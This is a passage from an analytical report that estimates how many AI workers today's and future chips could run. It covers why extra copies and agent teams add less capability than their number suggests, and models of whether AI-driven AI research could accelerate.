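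### How many copies could run at once?

The supply of chips limits how many copies of an AI model can run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025, when they made up roughly 40 percent of AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all the chips run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. Models read and write text in tokens, word fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. The more tokens a model must read before it answers, the fewer it can write.

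Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users would accept, so dividing by 35 gives the largest number of copies that could write at once at an acceptable speed:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Copies writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

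Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the number of copies would pass the world's population in early 2028 for the first row, early 2029 for the middle row (which is typical of coding agents), and 2031 for the last row. Ngcaba's forecast is therefore just about possible given the supply of chips, at least if the chips do little else. Agents also spend time waiting for websites and other programs, so more of them could exist than are writing at any moment.

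### Turning tokens into people

Because counting agents depends so much on definitions, some researchers estimate human-equivalents instead, meaning the number of people who would be needed to do the same work. One way is to divide the tokens that AI systems handle by the tokens a person could produce:

human-equivalents = tokens per month / (tokens per second for one person × 576,000)

A full-time worker works about 160 hours a month, or 576,000 seconds. At 10 tokens a second, that worker would produce about 5.8 million tokens a month. If AI systems handle 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) tokens a month, they match about 170 million such workers. If a worker produces only 1 token a second, the number rises to 1.7 billion.

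Both speeds are defensible. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, slightly faster than the 380 that Denain and colleagues use for human thought. One token a second is about 45 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed.

Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products as of May 2026, the latest published total, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). In October 2026, its API alone, through which other companies' software uses its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers.

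| What the total covers | Tokens per month | People at 10 tokens a second | People at 1 token a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's API, October 2026 | 1.4 quadrillion | 240 million | 2.4 billion |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 560 million | 5.6 billion |
| All providers, early 2026 | 13 quadrillion | 2.3 billion | 23 billion |

The last figure is nearly three times the number of people alive. AI systems obviously weren't doing that much work in early 2026.

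One problem is that models read most of these tokens rather than write them. If Google's models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes, they write about 360 trillion a month. That lowers the estimate from 560 million people to 62 million.

Agents read even more, because they often reread their earlier work before each new step. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens per step and rereads everything it has written, after 50 steps it will have written 50,000 tokens and read more than 1.2 million. That is about 25 times as much reading as writing, but it shouldn't count as the thinking of 25 people, because the agent is rereading the same text.

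Text that a model writes isn't necessarily useful either. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than use or practical value. An agent that fails still uses tokens, and OpenAI's agents often fail at research tasks. A better model may also solve a problem in half as many tokens, and this method would then count it as half as many people.

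Estimates of how many workers Meta's own AI use equals depend heavily on whether they count all the tokens the models process or only those they write. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. At 10 tokens a second per person, that is the work of 10 million people, or more than 120 per employee, already above the ratio that Huang hopes for in 2036. But Epoch AI assumes that the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, which leaves about 1 million written tokens per employee per day, or the output of about five people.

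Comparing finished tasks brings the number down much further. Denain and colleagues report that GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do a software task from METR's tests that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. By this standard, AI gave each Meta employee the help of between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter workers. This seems the most sensible of the three conversions because it starts from work that somebody needed done, although METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

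Growth in token use is easier to interpret than the total, because a constant error in the exchange rate cancels out. Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. It grew about 50-fold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second, so its doubling time lengthened from roughly two months to more than four. Google's API handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and its traffic has recently doubled about every six months. By the test used for other trends, token use at Google is growing extremely fast but no longer accelerating.

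### How many workers could today's chips run?

The other method starts from the available computing power. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models rather than training them. Those chips could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

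They compared this with an estimate from ChatGPT's traffic. Four billion messages a day, at about 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens, and API use adds another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

They then converted the tokens into people in two ways. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for METR's tasks instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million people. The combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

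Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about one five-hundredth of the world's workforce. Denain and colleagues stress that the number applies only to tasks AI systems can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. But AI systems do those tasks cheaply. For example, an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while the same work might cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

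Another version of the method divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, OpenAI's chips match only about 100,000 people, 70 times fewer than the main estimate. (Denain and colleagues write 500 times, which doesn't fit their own numbers.) If a brain does 10¹⁸, the highest estimate that Nordhaus cites, the chips match about 100 people. Estimates of the brain's computing power currently vary too widely for this method to give a reliable count of workers.

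Two estimates from personal sites cover more than one company. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that, on tasks models can already solve, an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that one digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 a second during working hours, and that cloud services use half their capacity to leave room for busy periods.

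| Estimate | Chips or services covered | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Milkweed | All Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | At most 8 million |
| 01.me | All major AI services, early 2026 | 6.8 million |

The estimates agree mostly by coincidence, since they cover different chips. At 01.me's rate for converting tokens to workers, OpenAI alone would do the work of about 10 million employees, based on the 19 trillion tokens a day that Denain and colleagues attribute to it. Milkweed's figure of 8 million is the number of workers at any given moment. Chips can run 168 hours a week, so they could do the work of about 34 million people with 40-hour jobs.

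All three figures are also getting old. The estimate of 7 million workers is based on 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but OpenAI's total computing power reached 1.7 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If nothing else changed, this increase would raise the estimate to about 11 million workers.

Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5, so it may need a similar number of tokens for a day's work. If every Blackwell chip ran Kimi K2.6 day and night, Epoch AI's figures for the chips imply that they could do the work of 65 to 650 million people, assuming each request involves reading 25,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens per request, the range is 5 to 54 million. In reality, most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

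With fast growth, even a 750-fold difference in the starting number of digital workers shifts the date when they would match the world's workforce by only five or six years. If the number at OpenAI grew 3.4-fold a year from 7 million in late 2025, it would reach about 3.6 billion, the size of the world's workforce, in late 2030. Starting from 400,000 would delay this to 2033, and starting from 300 million would bring it forward to 2027.

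That calculation assumes that chip supply keeps growing at the same rate, which would be hard to sustain because AI companies' capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Capacity equal to 3.6 billion workers on software tasks also wouldn't help much with physical work, such as repairing a roof.

### How have the older estimates held up?

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, collects earlier guesses about the size of a future AI workforce. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, expected OpenAI to be able to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel, and 30 million of GPT-6. His first guess was fairly close. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for about 6 million copies writing 35 tokens a second each. His second guess requires a tenfold increase, which would take about 20 months if OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year, as it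 did in 2025, or longer if each copy of the newer model needs more computing power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that companies could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once they had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. That number no longer looks far-fetched, since it falls within the range estimated for Blackwell chips when each request involves reading 25,000 tokens. But he was describing machines that could take over whole jobs, while the current estimates cover only the tasks that models can already do.

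## Does having more machines mean having more capability?

The history of machines gives little support for the usual assumption in estimates of an AI workforce that a thousand copies of a program do a thousand times as much as one. A few machines have sometimes been enough to outpace everyone, and billions of others have been built without outpacing anyone.

In arithmetic, a few machines can outpace many people. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares calculating devices with a person using pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The typical device of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as that person, the typical machine of the 1940s about 1,670 times, and the typical computer of the 1950s about 118,000 times. Nordhaus warns that the figures before 1945 may contain large errors. Manufacturers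 had made about 910,000 calculating machines by 1920, and each needed a clerk to work the keys. At those speeds, about 140 typical computers from the 1950s could have done as much arithmetic as all of those machines together.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a single program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Adding more people to the human side wouldn't help much. In 1999 Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet, and he won. A vote can stop one player's blunder, but it doesn't let the crowd see much further ahead than its best members.

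Simple controllers, the small chips inside thermostats and washing machines, are the opposite case. If each does 10 million calculations a second, a billion of them do 10¹⁶, half of Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. But together they can only do what one of them can do, in more places at once, because each has very little memory, runs one fixed program and has no connection to most of the others.

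### When did tractors overtake horses?

Tractors passed horses twice on American farms, first in power and then in number. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimated the pulling power of both, in millions of horsepower:

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
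| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Tractors overtook horses and mules in total power in the 1930s, probably around the middle of the decade, but didn't outnumber them until more than a decade later. The 1954 farm census found about 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). In 1920 there were only 246,000 tractors and more than 25 million animals, but each tractor had about ten horsepower and each animal about 0.8, so one tractor had the power of about a dozen animals.

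Even horsepower is an imperfect measure of what tractors could do. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* explains that early tractors were good at plowing but too heavy and too low to work between rows of growing corn or cotton. Farmers needed horses for that until lighter, higher models arrived in the mid-1920s. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

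Tractors also replaced far fewer people than their power might suggest, because each one did the work of many horses but still needed a driver. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, equal to about 1.7 million workers. Farms then had more than 4.5 million tractors, so on this cautious estimate each one replaced about 0.4 of a worker.

### Why ten workers rarely work ten times as fast

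Some steps in a job can't start until others are finished. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that these steps limit how much extra processors can help, and the same is true of workers and AI agents. If a share s of the job is sequential, N workers can finish it at most S times as fast as one:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one worker ten hours, and one of those hours is sequential, meaning it can't be split among workers. Nine workers can share the other nine hours and finish the whole job in two hours. A million workers would still need slightly over an hour. When 10 percent of a job is sequential, no number of workers can speed it up more than tenfold.

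Workers also spend time coordinating. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this in Amdahl's law by multiplying N by an efficiency E, the share of the workers' effort left after coordination. In its code review example, 20 percent of the work is sequential and E is 0.8. The table compares this with the simple case above.

| Workers | Speed-up with 10% sequential, no coordination cost | Speed-up with 20% sequential, E = 0.8 |
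|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 |

This probably overstates the performance of large teams, because E stays the same however many workers there are. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to communicate, and 32 agents form 496. If E falls by more than half when a team doubles, the larger team takes longer to finish.

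In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of AI agents ran experiments on training a small language model. Using four chips instead of one made the experiments 2.18 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, about 28 percent of the time was sequential, so even unlimited chips would have made them only 3.6 times as fast. The agents spent much of this sequential time reasoning between short training runs. The researchers think that starting the next experiment as soon as any chip was free would reduce it, so the limit came partly from how they had organized the work.

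Agents that divide up a job may also produce parts that don't fit together. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes a team that planned collision-free routes for three agents. Its members searched for better routes in parallel but found and repaired conflicts between the routes sequentially. Parallel search made the team faster overall, though a model that could reliably write the whole plan at once would have avoided the repairs.

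### What happens when researchers add agents?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams of agents beat a single agent by as much as 80.8 percent at financial analysis, where a coordinating agent could hand out separate parts of a question. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the one before. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

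The researchers gave teams and single agents the same computing budget, so each agent on a team had less. This is a good way to test whether dividing up the work helps, but a harsh way to test whether more machines help, because a company that adds agents usually adds computing power too.

Adding AI agents to a programming task can lower the success rate. *CooperBench* (2026) compared pairs of AI agents, each adding one feature to a shared program, with a single agent adding both. The pairs did worse with every model tested. Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. In a further test, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

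Some of that fall would happen even without coordination problems, since more agents have more chances to fail. If two agents succeed together 68.6 percent of the time and fail independently, each succeeds about 83 percent of the time. Three such agents would all succeed 57 percent of the time, and four 47 percent. The measured rates are well below that, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other.

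Discussion among copies of a model can make their answers worse as well as better. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of one model discuss exam questions for three rounds before one of them gave the answer. One of the models tested got 61 percent of abstract algebra questions right with two copies, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. The conversations were padded to the same length, so the decline didn't come simply from having more to read. But there were only 17 questions, each run three times, and the best and worst results differ by six answers out of 51. The models were also from 2024, so the idea that accuracy peaks at a certain team size is more credible than the specific peak at four copies.

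In another experiment, described in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. Token use per agent fell until the team had six to eight members, then rose. Total token use rose with every increase in team size. These figures don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

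The gains are clearest when agents work on a problem separately and someone keeps the best result. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four separate agents beat one by 21 percent on a programming problem but did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model. On the programming problem, they improved by only 1.2 percent during the second half of their budget. On another task, a team whose agents communicated and periodically discarded their earlier sessions finished 15 percent ahead of the separate agents. Some of the slowdown therefore came from the agents' accumulated history, and adding more agents that also kept their history would not have fixed it.

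### Why copies make the same mistakes

Voting should make a group more reliable than its members. If 15 people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95 percent of the time. But if they all learned the same wrong fact from the same book, the majority will be wrong too.

AI models often make the same errors, even when the models come from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

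On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The paper takes this as a sign that the group knew the answers but couldn't identify them. That is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be correct 98.7 percent of the time.

The effect is also large in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors always rise and fall together. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. When n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

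effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a million are worth about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1, and a very large crowd is worth five.

These were three different models, and copies of one model probably have even more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve. Researchers can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions or information, but that doesn't change what the model learned in training.

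### When copies do add up

Shared mistakes matter much less if someone can cheaply tell a right answer from a wrong one. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and programmers can run tests on code. One success among many failures is then enough. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

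An agent that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts would have a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so extra attempts stop helping sooner. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of them. A few more attempts with a perfect checker might have raised its success rate from about half to two-thirds, but probably not much further.

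*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) measured how results improved with up to about 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small Chinese model. Each copy worked alone and only the best score counted, so adding copies could never make the result worse. Depending on the task, the first 20 copies produced 60 to 94 percent of the gain from using about 100, and the remaining 80 or so added the rest.

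Organizing the copies into small teams made them more useful. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 1.27 percent when agents worked in teams and by 0.64 percent when they worked alone. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams beat both 100 separate agents and one big team. Teams of ten also overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models, at the same cost. Using many copies of a weaker model can therefore sometimes make up for its lower ability, at least on tasks that a program can score.

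People can also redesign a job so that more of it can be done in parallel. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines using about $20,000 of computing, and their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

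At one point, all 16 agents were stuck on the same task, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. Linux failed to build, and each agent found the same bug, so extra agents didn't help. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the files, and left a different random selection to the new compiler in each test. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

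This is impressive evidence that more copies can mean more capability, but the conditions were unusually good. GCC already did what the new compiler was supposed to do, so it could be used to check the new compiler's work. A team designing a new product doesn't have such a reference. The new compiler's programs also ran slower than those GCC produced with GCC's optimizations switched off.

AI agents can also work faster than people, which speeds up the sequential steps as well. If agents do the whole job and each works five times as fast as a person, the job takes a fifth as long, even though Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding more agents. Another advantage is that a developer can improve a model once and give the improvement to every copy, while a company has to train its employees one by one, though a new defect spreads to every copy just as easily. Neither advantage speeds up the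 steps that people still do.

### Does more code mean more finished software?

Software companies show what happens when machines speed up only part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examines a company that had set a target of doubling its output. AI can help programmers write twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but someone still has to decide whether each change is safe to accept.

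AI-written code may take more of a reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If a company doubled its pull requests by adding AI-written ones that followed that pattern, its reviewers would have about 2.1 times as many rounds to do. Companies can skip some reviews or have AI agents do them, but then they depend more on the agents being right.

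In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. They counted commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

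Most of that increase never reached users. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 report on the study, developers who used AI started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law shows how making coding 2.8 times as fast, a 180 percent increase, could raise releases by only 30 percent. This would happen if coding were 36 percent of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. This is a simplification, since a commit isn't a fixed amount of work, but Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another method. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI work is worth much less without more human work to go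 with it. That estimate is far below 1, the value at which runaway growth becomes possible in Nordhaus's model.

Download figures need careful interpretation because people have limited time for apps, so more apps may simply divide the same audience. A program that a small firm writes for its own staff may never appear in an app store. Still, 30 percent more releases is a real gain, and it may grow if agents learn to test and review code as well as they write it. For now, AI would appear to have nearly tripled software output if measured by commits, but might appear to have had no effect if measured by downloads.

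### Why a kitchen is harder than a mathematics exam

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but had great trouble seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He thought the reason was that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find walking across a room easier than algebra because they inherit most of the machinery for walking.

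AI systems are still much better at mathematics than at controlling robots. In late 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run by Stanford researchers, asked AI systems to control a robot through 50 household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Less than a year later, an AI system solved nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Robots may have improved in the meantime, but the competition was easier than real housework in one respect, because nothing in a simulation breaks permanently.

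Copies also lose much of their advantage when the work is physical. A software agent can write 100 versions of a program and keep one, but a robot that tries 100 ways to pick up a wine glass needs time for each attempt and may break some glasses. Checking the result can take as long as doing the job. Robots can still share what they learn, so each new one wouldn't have to start from scratch.

The paradox is weaker in places that people have arranged to suit machines. Factory robots weld car bodies faster than people can because each body arrives in the same position. Tractors likewise became more useful as manufacturers redesigned farm implements to work with them. Cotton picking was one of the last farm jobs to be mechanized. When mechanical pickers spread after the Second World War, those used in the humid South lost more of the crop than hand pickers did. They worked well in dry west Texas,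 so much of America's cotton growing moved west.

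## Could machines that improve machines remove the limit?

Human population growth stopped accelerating once extra food no longer led to more inventors. AI could restart that feedback, because a better AI system can do some of the research that produces the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The term covers everything from a program that helps an engineer find bugs to a system that designs its own successor, so we learn little from hearing that it has begun. The important question is whether each improvement adds enough research effort to find the next one, which is usually harder.

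### When would better AI speed up AI research?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in AI means efficiency, or how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each of them is.

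The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort. Researchers sometimes have the same idea or get in each other's way, so λ is 1 or less. If it is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.62 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found they do in chips and other industries. With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 24 percent if β is 0.4 and by 46 percent if β is 0.9. A laboratory that relies on people can therefore keep its percentage rate of progress steady only by hiring more of them.

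Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labor then depends on computing power, C, and on efficiency:

L = CA

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed supply of chips, this is the growth equation from the start of the report, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. Here is what happens when λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

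| | β = 0.4, so r = 1.3 | β = 0.7, so r = 1 | β = 0.9, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 20 years |

When r is 1.3, the formula reaches infinity after 5.3 years. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but AI still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in 20 years without any new chips.

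Many papers use the letter r for a different quantity, λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. In the examples above, it would be 1.75 and 0.78 rather than 1.3 and 0.8. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, so both give the same result on whether growth is hyperbolic, but their other values aren't interchangeable. This report calls λ/β the "returns ratio" from here on.

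Ord points out that in this model AI becomes more efficient but not more intelligent, so the number of AI workers grows while their quality stays the same. He treats it as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes their successors smarter.

### Why the loop can't run infinitely fast

One of Ord's two corrections to the standard model concerns double exponential growth, which keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity. This growth would happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form. In a continuous model, though, such growth requires a delicate balance, which can fail if ideas get slightly harder to find.

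The other correction makes that outcome much more likely. Developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and the usual equations leave it out.

Suppose A starts at 1, each generation adds A² to it, and a generation takes six months. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. A continuous version would reach infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version had only doubled.

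To reach infinity, AI developers would have to fit infinitely many generations into a limited time. The generation time would therefore have to shrink toward zero, and do so fast enough, like the doubling times at the start of the report. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast on the new ones. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the formula reaches infinity after four years.

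The size of each improvement hardly matters. However large the improvements are, A reaches infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough. If they do, A reaches it even when each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects these rewrites to stop helping unless the model itself changes. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips can take decades. He thinks progress might speed up while AI takes over slow human steps, then continue exponentially at machine speed, and finally flatten into an S-curve.

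Progress in the middle phase could still be very fast. If each generation is 50 percent more efficient than the last, efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year when a generation takes a year, and about 130-fold a year when it takes a month. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

A measure can also go to infinity while the ability it measures stays finite. If an AI system stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a bit like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but it might still be worse than people at learning something new.

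### Is the feedback strong enough?

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio from past data. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λA^(−β). This stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so during a period of steady progress

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The paper also lists earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025):

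| Estimate | Field | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with both runaway growth and a gradual slowdown. The highest estimate is for language models, the most relevant field, but it comes from a short, unusual period in which computing power and staff grew together.

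Davidson and Houlden used their estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to simulate what would follow if AI could do all AI research. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Those figures also depend on how far AI is from the physical limits of efficiency, and estimates of that distance are largely guesswork.

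Tadepalli objects to assuming that researchers are interchangeable. Jones's equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

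The capability estimate combines METR's time horizons with an assumption about how research divides into short and long tasks. Together they imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that AI can't yet do. This gives capability a returns ratio of 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency would be the likely bottleneck.

In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The most important input is how fast efficiency grows. Explosions occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew fastest and in none of the fifth where it grew slowest. Published estimates of that growth range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

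The capability figure looks too high. METR's longest measured horizon rose from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If Tadepalli's assumption holds for tasks of that length, AI became able to do about three-quarters of the remaining research work in roughly half a year. Nothing that AI companies have reported about their own research suggests a change that large.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different test, which is how much more productive researchers become when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index. In the past, each point has required about 15 percent more efficiency. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. Each point must therefore make research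 at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips.

The paper roughly estimates the actual gain at 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that their productivity had increased fourfold, which is 9 percent a point, compounded over 16 points. The increase would have had to be about ninefold to meet the threshold. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that they seem to be getting stronger.

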